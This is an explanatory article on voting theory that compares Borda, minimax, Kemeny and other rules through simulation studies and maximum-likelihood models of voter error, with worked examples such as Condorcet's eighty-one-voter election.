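# Simulation studies of Borda, minimax and other voting rules, and why their results depend on the voter model

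## The voting rules, the simulated voters and the measure of success

A voting rule is a procedure that picks a winner from a set of ballots. Few people object to majority voting between two candidates, but with three or more, sensible rules can elect different candidates from the same ballots. Scholars have disagreed about which rule to prefer since the 1780s, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, both members of the French Academy of Sciences, published rival ideas.

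Researchers can compare voting rules by listing the logical properties each has or lacks, or by simulation. In a simulation, a program invents voters, gives them opinions about invented candidates, fills in their ballots, applies each rule and counts how often each rule elects the best candidate. Because the researchers made up the opinions, they know who the best candidate is, which nobody knows in a real election. The results conflict, however. Borda's rule can beat minimax when candidates differ in quality, and lose to it when voters favour the candidate whose views are closest to their own.

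### Ballots, margins and majority cycles

A ranked ballot lists the candidates in order of preference, so a set of ballots is enough to work out the result between any two candidates. The head-to-head margin of X over Y is the number of voters who rank X above Y minus the number who rank Y above X. A margin of −6 means that X loses to Y by six votes.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. An election without one, usually because the majority preferences form a cycle, is a Condorcet paradox. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, recounts an example of Condorcet's with sixty voters and three options, in which 33 voters prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c, and 35 prefer c to a. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one is Condorcet-consistent. Condorcet-consistent rules can therefore disagree only in a paradox.

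### Borda takes the total, minimax the worst result

Under the Borda rule, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower, and the candidate with the most points wins. With four candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none.

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest. In Condorcet's cycle, a's only loss is by 10 votes, b's by 6 and c's by 24, so minimax elects b. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) point out in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* that the minimax winner is also the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner, meaning it needs the fewest additional voters to become one. Here b would need seven new voters who rank it first, while a would need eleven and c twenty-five.

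Borda seems to work from positions on a ballot and minimax from two-way contests, but both need only the head-to-head results. A voter who places X above three rivals gives X three Borda points, and also gives X one vote in each of three head-to-head contests. So X's Borda score is simply the number of votes X collects over all those contests. Write v(X,Y) for the number of voters who rank X above Y. Then:

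Borda score of X = the sum of v(X,Y) over all rivals Y.

If each of n voters ranks all c candidates, v(X,Y) equals half of n plus half of X's margin over Y, and the same score becomes:

Borda score of X = ½ × [(c − 1) × n + the sum of X's margins].

Because the term (c − 1) × n is the same for every candidate, Borda elects the candidate with the highest average margin. Minimax elects the candidate whose lowest margin is highest.

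A Condorcet winner beats every rival head to head, so its Borda score is always above average, but Borda can still elect a rival with one narrow defeat and a few landslide wins. Minimax always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but it considers only each candidate's worst result, so it can elect someone who loses every contest. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, discusses a well-known case with eleven voters. Candidate D loses to A, B and C by one vote each, while A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by margins of three, three and five. Minimax elects D, while Borda elects A, with 18 points, and puts D last, with 15.

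Darlington defends the choice of D. He found positions for the voters and candidates on three political issues such that voters who prefer the nearest candidate would cast exactly these ballots. D's average distance from the voters is about 42, while every other candidate's is at least 78. Because he chose the positions to make this point, the example proves that D can be the best choice, but not how often such a candidate would be best.

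### Eighty-one voters, two winners

Condorcet's best-known objection to Borda uses eighty-one voters and three candidates, Peter, Paul and Jack:

| Voters | 30 | 1 | 29 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | Peter | Peter | Paul | Paul | Jack | Jack |
| Middle | Paul | Jack | Peter | Jack | Peter | Paul |
| Bottom | Jack | Paul | Jack | Peter | Paul | Peter |

Each row of the next table holds the votes that one candidate wins against the others.

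| | Against Peter | Against Paul | Against Jack | Borda score | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | – | 41 | 60 | 101 | +1 |
| Paul | 40 | – | 69 | 109 | −1 |
| Jack | 21 | 12 | – | 33 | −57 |

Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so he is the Condorcet winner and minimax elects him. Borda elects Paul, who has 109 points to Peter's 101. Paul gets one vote fewer than Peter in their direct contest but nine more than Peter does against Jack, so he leads by eight points.

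Condorcet thought this absurd, because a majority prefers Peter to Paul and, in his view, the votes that either man wins against Jack have no bearing on the choice between them. Young explains that the objection applies to more rules than Borda's. Any rule that awards a fixed number of points for each place, with a higher place always worth more, must elect Paul here, because both men come last on 11 ballots but Paul comes first on 39 and Peter on only 31.

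Borda's supporters can reply that a voter who ranks Jack between Peter and Paul may see a wider gap between them. Ten voters do this with Paul on top, and only one does it with Peter on top. If each step down the ballot lowers every voter's satisfaction by the same amount, Borda scores measure satisfaction, and Paul is the better choice by eight units. If instead every voter cares equally about the choice between Peter and Paul, wherever Jack falls, Peter is better by one unit. The ballots are identical in both cases. Whether Jack's position carries information depends on how voters form their rankings, and a similar question arises if they are all trying to judge who is ablest. Any simulation has to rest on an assumption about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the dispute between supporters of the Condorcet winner and supporters of the Borda winner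 as still open.

### Six other rules

Several more rules recur in the simulation literature. Most of them side with Peter.

| Rule | How it finds the winner | Winner among the 81 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Elect the candidate with the most first places | Paul |
| Instant runoff (also Hare) | Remove the candidate with the fewest first places, move those ballots to their next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority | Peter |
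| Coombs | As instant runoff, but remove the candidate with the most last places | Peter |
| Black | Elect the Condorcet winner; if there is none, elect the Borda winner | Peter |
| Schulze | Compare chains of head-to-head wins, each chain being as strong as its weakest link | Peter |
| Kemeny | Find the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs of candidates, and elect whoever tops it | Peter |

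Black, Schulze and Kemeny are Condorcet-consistent, like minimax. The sixty-voter cycle shows how Schulze and Kemeny, the more intricate two, work. Under the rule in Markus Schulze's *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), a's direct win over b has a strength of 6. But b beats c by 24 and c beats a by 10, which gives b a chain to a with a strength of 10, the smaller of the two margins, so b finishes ahead of a. For Kemeny, the sixty voters each have a preference on three pairs, or 180 preferences in all. The order b, c, a agrees with 104 of them, more than any other order, so b wins again.

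With three candidates, minimax, Schulze and Kemeny always pick the same winner, so *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) treats them as one rule. A simulation can distinguish them only if it has at least four candidates.

### The five parts of a simulation

The designer of a simulation has to choose five things: a voter model, which generates voters' preferences; the way voters with those preferences cast their ballots; the voting rules to compare; a criterion for the best candidate; and a statistic that summarizes thousands of elections in one number.

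In one comparison, Darlington ran 100,000 trials, each with ten candidates and 100 voters drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution over two issues. Voters ranked the candidates by distance from themselves, and for the few rules that used ratings or approvals, he derived those from the same distances. He ran thirteen rules on these ballots and, for each pair of rules, counted the trials in which one elected a candidate closer to the voters' average position than the other did. Changing any part of this design can reorder the rules.

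Voter models come in three main families. In impartial culture, each voter's ranking is drawn independently, and every ranking is equally likely. In a quality model, candidates differ on one trait that all voters value and perceive with error. In a spatial model, voters and candidates are points in a space of issues, and voters prefer nearer candidates. Some researchers take voters' opinions from surveys instead. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, counted how often papers at three artificial-intelligence conferences between 2010 and 2023 used each kind of model. Of the 130 papers with experiments on ranked ballots, 54.6% used impartial culture, 20% used a spatial model, and 28.5% used the Mallows model, a relative of the quality model in which each ballot is a noisy copy of one true order. Some papers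 used more than one. They call it "a bit worrisome" that 16.2% relied on impartial culture alone, which hardly anyone considers realistic.

The choice of voter model greatly affects the results. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* reproduces figures that Samuel Merrill published in 1988 for elections with five candidates and 1,000 voters. Under impartial culture, instant runoff elected the Condorcet winner in 88% of the elections that had one, and Borda in 85%. Under one of Merrill's spatial models, instant runoff did so in 34% and Borda in 84%.

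Simulations also need assumptions about how voters fill in their ballots, even when the voters are honest. In approval voting, for example, voters tick as many candidates as they like. Green-Armytage and colleagues used a number, called utility, for how much a voter values a candidate, and had each voter approve every candidate whose utility to that voter was average or better. Darlington used a higher threshold, three-quarters of the way from the voter's lowest rating to the highest. Voters may also leave their rankings unfinished, and *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) tests Borda and minimax on such ballots. Voters may lie, too. If nine of the thirty voters who rank Peter, Paul, Jack put Paul last instead, Paul's Borda score would drop to 100 and Peter would win with 101. Lying can also change the minimax winner, but in this election it takes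 more voters. Twenty-one of the twenty-nine who rank Paul, Peter, Jack would have to put Peter last to elect Paul.

Voting rules with the same name can work differently. Some versions of Coombs stop once a candidate has a majority of first places, while others keep removing candidates. Minimax can measure a loss by its margin or by the number of voters on the opposing side, and the two are equivalent only if every voter ranks every candidate. Studies also vary in how they handle ties. Green-Armytage and colleagues broke them by a fixed order of the candidates, whereas Darlington usually counted a tie against the rule that led to it, which penalises rules that often produce ties.

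The measure of success can determine in advance which rule does best. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) notes that some studies ask how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner and others how often it elects the Borda winner. By definition, minimax scores 100% on the first measure and Borda scores 100% on the second. A more neutral measure is how often a rule elects the candidate with the highest total utility across all voters. That candidate is often not the Condorcet winner. The two were the same in only 78% of Merrill's impartial-culture elections that had a Condorcet winner.

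Condorcet efficiency is how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner, among elections that have one. Condorcet-consistent rules differ only in elections without a Condorcet winner, so this measure cannot separate minimax from Black or Schulze. Studies that use total utility report either how often a rule elects the candidate with the highest total or how much of the available utility its winners deliver on average; social utility efficiency is a measure of the second kind. An erratic rule might elect the best candidate in 60 elections out of 100 and a dreadful one in the other 40, while a steady rule elects the best in 50 and a close runner-up in the rest. The erratic rule does better on frequency, and the steady one does better on average utility. Green-Armytage and colleagues calculated both kinds of figure for their 54 rules and found too little difference between them to justify printing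 both.

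## Voters who agree on the goal but misjudge the candidates

The eighty-one ballots alone don't determine whether Peter or Paul should win, because the answer depends on how the voters arrived at their rankings. Condorcet thought the voters all want the same thing and disagree because some of them judge wrongly. Young contrasts this "rationalist" view with the "relativist" view that dominates modern work on voting. In the relativist view, people differ in their values and a vote should strike a fair compromise.

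Condorcet's account fits some decisions well, though it sounds odd for a general election. A defendant either committed the crime or did not, and the jurors try to work out which. Young also mentions the Federal Reserve Board, whose members may all want the fastest long-run growth and still be unsure whether lower interest rates would bring it. In such cases, a voting rule is a way of estimating a fact, and the best rule is the one that most often gives the correct answer.

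### Turning votes into odds

Young starts with two options, a and b. A hundred people choose between them, each independently and with a 60% chance of being right, and 55 choose a. If a is right, 55 people were right and 45 were wrong, and if b is right, the reverse holds. The result is therefore (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, times as probable if a is right as if b is. By the same arithmetic, when voters differ in skill, each vote should have a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. On a committee where two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, each of the two more accurate members should have about 5.4 times the weight of each of the others.

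For three or more candidates, Condorcet assumed a true order of merit. A voter comparing any two candidates ranks them correctly with probability p, which is above one half and the same for every voter and every pair. Each judgement is independent of the voter's other judgements and of other voters' judgements. The odds of a correct judgement are r = p/(1 − p), so r is 1.5 when p is 0.6.

To find out how well a possible true order explains the ballots, count the head-to-head votes that agree with it. Young calls this number the order's support. Each vote that agrees contributes a factor of p to the probability of the ballots, and each vote that disagrees contributes 1 − p. Since the total number of votes is the same for every order:

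probability of the ballots, if a given order is true, is proportional to r^support.

The order with the most support is the Kemeny ranking, so Kemeny's rule finds the most probable true order. Condorcet solved the problem for three candidates but failed to extend his solution to more, and Young completed it two centuries later.

A voter who judges each pair separately can end up with Peter above Paul, Paul above Jack and Jack above Peter, which is not a ranking. Simulations usually discard such a ballot and draw another, which yields the Mallows model. The formula still holds, because the share of discarded ballots is the same whatever the true order is.

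### Peter, Paul and the crossover at 0.515

These are the six possible orders for Condorcet's eighty-one voters, with their support out of 243 head-to-head votes:

| True order | Support |
|---|---|
| Peter, Paul, Jack | 170 |
| Paul, Peter, Jack | 169 |
| Paul, Jack, Peter | 130 |
| Peter, Jack, Paul | 113 |
| Jack, Peter, Paul | 74 |
| Jack, Paul, Peter | 73 |

The most probable order has Peter on top, whatever the value of p. It does not follow that Peter is the candidate most likely to be best. Each candidate heads two of the orders, and the chance that a candidate is best is the sum of the chances of both:

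Peter: r^170 + r^113

Paul: r^169 + r^130

Jack: r^74 + r^73

If all six orders were equally likely before the vote, the chances of being the best candidate work out as follows.

| p | Peter | Paul | Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| 0.51 | 48% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.52 | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Peter and Paul are equally likely to be the best candidate when p is about 0.515. Below that, Paul, the Borda winner, is more likely to be best. The strongest order puts Peter first and leads by a single vote, but Paul's other order has 17 more votes behind it than Peter's other order, and that matters more when r is close to 1. Above the crossover, the weaker orders become negligible, and Peter's chance of being best equals p because his case rests only on his one-vote majority over Paul.

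The crossover depends on the number of voters as well as their preferences. Elkind and Shah point out in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that if each ballot is replaced by k copies of itself, the crossover value of r falls to its kth root. With 810 voters in the same proportions as the eighty-one, Paul would be ahead only if p were below about 0.5015.

The value of p that makes the ballots most probable is about 0.67, far above the crossover, and at that value Peter is twice as likely as Paul to be the best. But Condorcet's model fits his own example badly. With p at 0.67, about 54 of the 81 voters should pick the better of two neighbours in the true order, yet they split 41 to 40 over Peter and Paul. They agree far more about Jack. The natural explanation is that Peter and Paul are close in quality and Jack is well below both. The model cannot represent this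 because it uses the same p for every pair.

### Why very poor judges make Borda the best rule

Paul's lead at low p is an example of a general result. Young found in 1988 that when p is close enough to one half, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be best. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) proved this result for a wider class of models.

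The proof starts from the fact that when p is barely above one half, r is barely above 1. Write it as 1 + e, where e is tiny. Then r^s is approximately 1 + s × e, so adding up powers of r comes to the same thing as adding up supports. Now take all the orders headed by some candidate X. Every one of them agrees with all the votes that X won against rivals. For two candidates other than X, half of these orders have one on top and half have the other, so between them they collect the same total whoever X is. With m candidates there are (m − 1)! orders headed by X, and so:

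total support of the orders headed by X = (m − 1)! × X's Borda score + a constant.

The constant is the number of voters, 81. The two orders that put Peter first have a total support of 170 + 113 = 283, which is 2 × 101 + 81. The two that put Paul first have 169 + 130 = 299, which is 2 × 109 + 81.

The proof guarantees that Borda wins for every possible set of ballots only when voters are almost guessing at random. With eighty-one voters and three candidates, its margin of safety requires 1/r to be within 2^−243 of 1. The real crossover for Condorcet's ballots shows that this bound is cautious.

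Even under the same voter model, the best rule also depends on whether the election is meant to pick a winner or rank the candidates. Procaccia and colleagues considered the task of naming the top k candidates in the right order. When voters are nearly guessing, Borda is best for k = 1, Kemeny is best for the complete order, and a series of other rules is best for the values of k in between.

### Competent judges and the case for minimax

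When p is close to one, r is large and the highest power is much larger than the others, so the candidate most likely to be best is the one at the top of the order with the most support. With three candidates, this is always the minimax winner. If the majorities form a cycle, the best-supported order goes against the narrowest majority and puts the candidate who lost that contest first. With three candidates, any p above two-thirds is high enough for this result, however many people vote, because r is then above 2 and the best-supported order outweighs the two orders headed by any rival combined.

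The connection with minimax breaks down when there are four candidates. Young's 1988 analysis of this case rested on an example, and Elkind and Shah found that his calculation seems to allow cyclic truths, although he meant to consider only rankings. A cyclic truth can make sense if candidates differ in several qualities, because a may be better than b on balance, b better than c, and c better than a. When p is close to one, the most likely best candidate is the one whose head-to-head losses have the smallest total if cyclic truths are allowed, and the Kemeny winner if the truth must be a ranking. In a three-candidate cycle each candidate loses once, so the total loss is also the worst loss, and both methods agree with minimax.

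In Elkind and Shah's example, three voters rank four candidates a b c d, d a b c and c d b a. Every head-to-head margin is a single vote and every candidate loses at least once, so minimax has a four-way tie. Candidates a and d tie for the smallest total loss, and Kemeny elects d alone.

Darlington defends minimax with an example of eleven voters in which D is the minimax winner and A is the Borda winner. If those voters are judging quality in the way Condorcet supposed, then for every value of p above one half, D is the least likely to be the best candidate. At p = 0.6, D has a 12% chance of being the best and A has a 38% chance. Darlington's argument for D assumes instead that the voters prefer the nearest candidate, and a rule that uses only the ballots cannot distinguish the two situations.

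Minimax fares no better with other kinds of error. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) examined whether each common rule always elects the most probable winner under some model of independent voter error. Such a model exists for Borda but not for minimax. In their model for Borda, each extra Borda point a ballot gives the true best candidate doubles the ballot's probability, so with three candidates a voter puts the best one first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7.

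No such model exists for minimax. With independent errors, the probabilities from two groups of ballots multiply, so a candidate who is the most probable winner on each group's ballots must also be the most probable winner on the pooled ballots. Minimax can violate this. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example with four candidates, a wins in each group with a worst loss of 6 votes, while c has a worst loss of 10 in each. But c's heavy losses in one group are largely offset by the other group's votes, so c wins on the pooled ballots with a worst loss of 2, compared with 4 for a.

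This is a weakness of minimax as an estimator, but the test is a poor guide to which rule to use, because every rule that awards fixed points for each place on the ballot passes it, including plurality. Conitzer and Sandholm themselves ask how reasonable the models are that make these rules optimal.

### When it is easier to tell good from bad

Condorcet assumed that a voter is as likely to order the best two candidates correctly as the best and the worst. Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, let accuracy rise with the distance between the two candidates in the true order. In a special case of his model, the logarithm of the odds of ordering them correctly is proportional to that distance, so if the odds are r for neighbours, they are r² for candidates two places apart and r³ for candidates three places apart. When r is 1.5, the chances of a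 correct ordering at these three distances are 60%, 69% and 77%.

Truchon proved that the most probable true order is then exactly the Borda ranking, for any number of voters and without assuming that they are noisy. The evidence for an order is now the sum of the pairwise votes that agree with it, each multiplied by the number of places between the two candidates. If two neighbours in the order trade places, their distances to every other candidate change by one, so each vote that either of them wins counts for one unit more or less. The net change is the difference between their Borda scores. The most probable order must therefore list the candidates by Borda score, because otherwise swapping two neighbours would improve it.

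For the eighty-one voters, the order Paul, Peter, Jack has evidence of 40 + 60 + 2 × 69 = 238, and the order Peter, Paul, Jack has 41 + 69 + 2 × 60 = 230. The difference of 8 equals Paul's lead over Peter in Borda points. With r at 1.5, Paul's order is 1.5^8, or about 26, times as probable as Peter's, whereas under Condorcet's constant p, Peter's order was 1.5 times as probable as Paul's.

A small rise in accuracy for candidates further apart puts Paul ahead. If voters get neighbours right 60% of the time in the separate comparisons from which the model builds each ballot, Paul's order becomes the more probable once they get candidates two places apart right more than about 61% of the time. Paul gets nine more votes against Jack than Peter does, and a little extra weight on those nine outweighs Peter's one-vote lead over Paul. Other profiles are less sensitive. For three candidates, Truchon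 reports earlier work with Mohamed Drissi in which the Kemeny order remains the most probable if accuracy on neighbours is high enough compared with how fast it improves with distance.

Truchon and Gordon (2007), in *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes*, simulated panels of three and nine figure-skating judges ranking three to ten skaters, and in some runs as many as twenty. They compared Borda, Kemeny, two rules that the International Skating Union had used, and a rule that picks the most probable order given the judges' true accuracy. They penalised each rule for every departure from the true ranking, using several penalty scales. Borda did well when the judges' accuracy rose with the distance between two skaters in the true ranking, for instance from 75% for neighbours to 88% for skaters two places apart and 95% for three, but poorly when accuracy was constant. The rule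 that used the judges' accuracy generally came out best, and it still did well when the accuracy figures were only roughly right.

### Rivals as measuring instruments

The argument so far treats a judgement as right or wrong. A more natural model is often that each candidate has some quality, which each voter perceives with an error. Borda's advantage then comes from averaging over all of a candidate's contests. Each contest between X and a third candidate gives some information about how good X is, so the contests together give more than any single one.

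Suppose voters' errors in judging quality are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The m candidates are almost equal in quality, but X is better than Y by a small amount d. If voters wrote down the quality they perceived, each voter's score for X would exceed their score for Y by d on average, with a variance of 2σ². The number of voters needed to tell X from Y would depend on the square of this average lead divided by the variance, which is d²/(2σ²).

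If voters only rank the candidates, each puts X above Y with a probability of about ½ + d/(2σ√π). X's margin over Y then averages d/(σ√π) per voter, with a variance of about 1. The squared mean divided by the variance is d²/(πσ²), which is 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the voters' exact perceptions.

The Borda scores add the contests with the m − 2 other candidates. Against each of them X wins d/(2σ√π) more votes per voter than Y does. X's total lead in Borda points is then m × d/(2σ√π) per voter, and its variance is m(m + 1)/6. The share of the information that survives is:

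efficiency of Borda scores = 3m / (π(m + 1)).

Statisticians know this as the efficiency of Friedman's rank test, which compares treatments by the same rank totals.

| Candidates | Direct contest | Borda scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

With ten candidates, comparing X and Y by Borda score on 100 ranked ballots is as reliable as comparing them on 87 ballots that record voters' exact perceptions. The direct contest between X and Y needs 36% more voters than Borda to be equally reliable. With three candidates, it needs only about 12% more.

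The argument holds only under two conditions. First, the other candidates must be close enough to X and Y that voters sometimes confuse them. If everyone ranks Jack last, the votes against Jack carry no information about Peter and Paul, and the difference between Peter's and Paul's Borda scores depends only on their direct contest. Second, the votes against third candidates must reflect the quality in question. If voters rank Paul above Jack because they share Paul's politics, those votes are not evidence that Paul is more able than Peter.

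### Simulated judges

Procaccia and colleagues took their problem from EteRNA, an online game whose players design RNA molecules. Laboratories can synthesise only a few designs a week, so the players vote on which to try. Some designs fold objectively better than others, so Condorcet's model applies. The goal is to include at least one excellent design in the batch.

In simulations where ten voters with p = 0.55 ranked ten candidates, Borda beat Kemeny, plurality, minimax and Copeland (which elects the candidate with the best record of head-to-head wins and losses) by a wide margin. Each result was the average of 10,000 trials. Borda's success rate was almost indistinguishable from that of the best possible rule, which was estimated by sampling true orders in proportion to their probability. Borda also did best with 100 voters, twenty candidates and p = 0.505. Its lead was smaller at p =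 0.6, since ten voters of that skill were enough for most rules to find the best candidate.

These settings favor Borda. Procaccia and colleagues chose values of p that kept success rates away from 0 and 1, and at those values voters are nearly guessing. The choice is defensible, because it is hard to compare rules when all of them succeed. But the wide margins therefore apply to hard problems with few voters, not to elections on average.

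Elkind and Shah examined how often the value of p matters. They generated 5,000 sets of ballots at each of ten noise levels, with five or seven voters and five or seven candidates, and looked for every candidate who would be the most likely to be best at some value of p. In more than 80% of cases there was only one, so the best choice did not depend on how accurate the voters were. Borda and Kemeny can disagree only in the remaining cases. Elkind and Shah left out elections with three candidates because they believed Borda and Kemeny always agree there. The election with eighty-one voters is a counterexample, but it does not affect the results for five and seven candidates.

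Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, found a similar advantage for Borda with a different kind of error. In virtual democracy, a program learns people's preferences, predicts how they would vote on a new question and applies a voting rule to the predictions. The errors are the differences between voters' real preferences and the program's estimates, and a good rule usually elects the same winner from both. They proved that Borda is robust in this sense and that a class of other rules is not.

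### How many voters each rule needs

*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) examines how many ballots from the Mallows model a voting rule needs to recover the whole true order of the candidates with high probability. Kemeny needs the fewest. For Kemeny, Schulze and every other rule that returns the order given by the pairwise majorities whenever they form one, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is the slowest growth any rule can achieve.

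Plurality does far worse because it counts only first places, which the weakest candidates almost never get. To order the bottom two correctly, it needs enough voters that someone ranks one of them first by mistake. With thirty candidates and p = 0.6, Caragiannis and colleagues' formula implies that plurality needs more than 10,000 voters for a 75% chance of getting the whole order right. A few hundred are enough for Kemeny or Schulze.

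Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the number of votes Borda needs grows no faster than the square of the number of candidates multiplied by a logarithm. Borda may need far fewer, so how far it falls behind Kemeny is an open question. The test's design also favours Kemeny, because p is constant and success means getting every place right. Plurality's defects matter much less when the aim is to name a single winner. Caragiannis and colleagues cite work by Flavio Chierichetti and Jon Kleinberg, who studied noisy signals about one correct answer and found that plurality is not far from the best possible.

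*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) replaces the true order of the candidates with utilities, and voters are more likely to rank a candidate highly the more they value that candidate. It compares rules by their worst case, measured by how far the winner's total utility can fall short of the best available. Borda and Copeland both have much better guarantees than plurality.

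### When voters make the same mistakes

Averaging cancels voters' errors only if the errors are independent. Voters who rely on the same misleading newspaper will make the same mistake, and more ballots will not remove it. Even a small correlation matters. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.05, n voters provide as much information as n/(1 + 0.05 × (n − 1)) independent voters, so 81 ballots provide about as much information as 16 independent ones.

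Shared errors make every rule less reliable and also change how the rules compare. If five of Condorcet's ballots carry only as much information as one independent ballot, the crossover between Peter and Paul moves from p = 0.515 to about 0.574. Paul, the Borda winner, is then more likely than Peter to be the best candidate over a range of p nearly five times as wide. With less evidence in the ballots, the most probable order has a smaller lead over the others, so the combined probability of several orders matters more. No rule can correct a mistake that all the voters share, such as an inflated opinion of Paul.

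A single voter's errors may also be related. A voter who overrates Jack is likely to rank him too high against both Peter and Paul, but Condorcet treated those as independent mistakes. Truchon and Gordon point out that requiring consistent rankings already violates his assumption, because a judge who puts s above t and t above u must also put s above u. They would have preferred a model that generates complete rankings directly, but they considered this a daunting task for the number of skaters they had in mind and kept the pairwise model for practical reasons.

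Conitzer and Sandholm show that if voters are not assumed to be independent, any voting rule is the best estimator under some model of error. The model only has to exclude the ballots on which the rule would fail. An argument that a rule is optimal because voters make mistakes therefore depends on how well it describes those mistakes. Elkind and Shah call the Mallows model "somewhat unrealistic", citing work by Andrew Mao, Ariel Procaccia and Yiling Chen on voting in human-computation systems. They say the model is popular partly because it is convenient, as it sets the level of noise with a single number.

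## Voters with independent random utilities

In many simulations, the program gives voters random tastes, and there is no correct answer for them to find. The simplest version gives every voter a utility between 0 and 1 for every candidate, drawing each number independently with all values equally likely. Voters rank the candidates from highest utility to lowest, and the best candidate is the one with the highest total utility across all voters.

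### Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture

This method favours no candidate, so every ranking is equally likely, a model called impartial culture. In *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation*, Rolland, Aubin and colleagues (2021) trace the model to work by Guilbaud in 1952. A simulation that uses only ballots can draw the rankings without generating utilities.

A related model, impartial anonymous culture, dates from the 1970s. It makes every possible count of the rankings equally likely, regardless of who cast which ballot. If three voters choose between two candidates, the count can be 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–3, so the vote is unanimous half the time. Under impartial culture it is unanimous only a quarter of the time, because the voters act like three coin tosses. With 1,000 voters, impartial culture nearly always gives each of the two candidates between 469 and 531 votes,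 while impartial anonymous culture makes every split from 1,000–0 to 0–1,000 equally likely. Voters are not independent under impartial anonymous culture, which is equivalent to drawing a random share of the electorate for each ranking and then drawing the voters from those shares. With three candidates and a very large electorate, a Condorcet paradox occurs in about 8.8% of elections under impartial culture and in 6.25% under impartial anonymous culture.

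Large electorates under impartial culture are close to a tie. If 1,000 voters have utilities for three candidates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best candidate's mean utility is typically only about 0.008 above the average candidate's.

### Why Borda elects the candidate with the highest expected total

A voting rule that uses only rankings cannot add up utilities, but it can estimate them. A voter's utilities for m candidates cut the line from 0 to 1 into m + 1 gaps. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, explain why the gaps all have the same average length. Place m + 1 random points on a circle, so that by symmetry no gap between neighbours differs on average from any other. Cut the circle at one of the points, and it becomes a line with m random points on it. Each gap therefore averages 1/(m + 1), and:

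expected utility of a voter's k-th lowest candidate = k / (m + 1).

A candidate in that position is above k − 1 rivals and gets k − 1 Borda points from the voter. Adding up over all n voters gives:

expected total utility of X, given the ballots = (X's Borda score + n) / (m + 1).

The Borda winner therefore has the highest expected total utility for every possible set of ballots, so no other rule that uses only rankings can do better on average. Among Condorcet's eighty-one voters, Paul's expected total is (109 + 81)/4 = 47.5 and Peter's is 45.5. The real utilities vary around these averages, and Paul has about an 87% chance of a higher total than Peter.

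The derivation takes the ballots as given, so it does not depend on impartial culture. It would also work with ballots from the anonymous model or from a real election, as long as each voter's utilities behave like sorted uniform draws, whichever candidates they belong to. Rolland and colleagues suggest the option of rescaling each voter's utilities so that their favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0. Borda is still the best rule after this rescaling, because the candidates in between remain evenly spaced on average.

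According to the survey *Justificaciones de la regla de Borda*, Laplace defended Borda's points in 1795 using assumptions of equal probability. The modern version of the argument starts with Weber's *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978). Weber found Borda markedly more effective than plurality with three or more candidates and, with many candidates, essentially as effective as any voting system can be. Boutilier and colleagues describe his main theorem as showing that Borda is the best of the rules that award fixed points for each place, in the limit of a large electorate. Boutilier and colleagues' own result covers every ranking rule and any number of voters.

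### The size of Borda's lead

Social utility efficiency measures how much of the available gain a rule delivers:

social utility efficiency = (winner's average total − random candidate's average total) / (best candidate's average total − random candidate's average total).

Efficiency is 100% for a rule that always elects the best candidate and 0% for one that picks a candidate at random. In a large electorate, the efficiency of a rule that awards points equals the correlation between the points a voter gives a candidate and the voter's utility for that candidate, measured relative to the voter's average utility. With m candidates and uniform utilities, this correlation is √(m/(m + 1)) for Borda and √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality.

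| Candidates | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 5 | 65% | 91% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% |

With two candidates, both rules are majority rule, which falls short of 100% because ballots do not record how strongly voters feel.

Minimax awards no points, but its efficiency with three candidates can be worked out by splitting each head-to-head margin into two parts. One part is two-thirds of the difference between the two Borda scores, and the other is a cyclic part, which is the same in all three contests and equals a third of the sum of the margins around the cycle. Peter's one-vote win over Paul consists of −5⅓ from the Borda scores and +6⅓ from the cyclic part. If utilities are uniform and independent, the cyclic part carries no information about which candidate the voters value more, so it only adds noise. The two rules disagree in about 12% of large elections,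 and minimax then elects the Borda runner-up, who is usually close behind. Minimax's overall efficiency is about 84%.

Efficiency percentages make these differences look larger than they are. With 1,000 voters and three candidates, the Borda winner's mean utility exceeds the minimax winner's by about 0.0002 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

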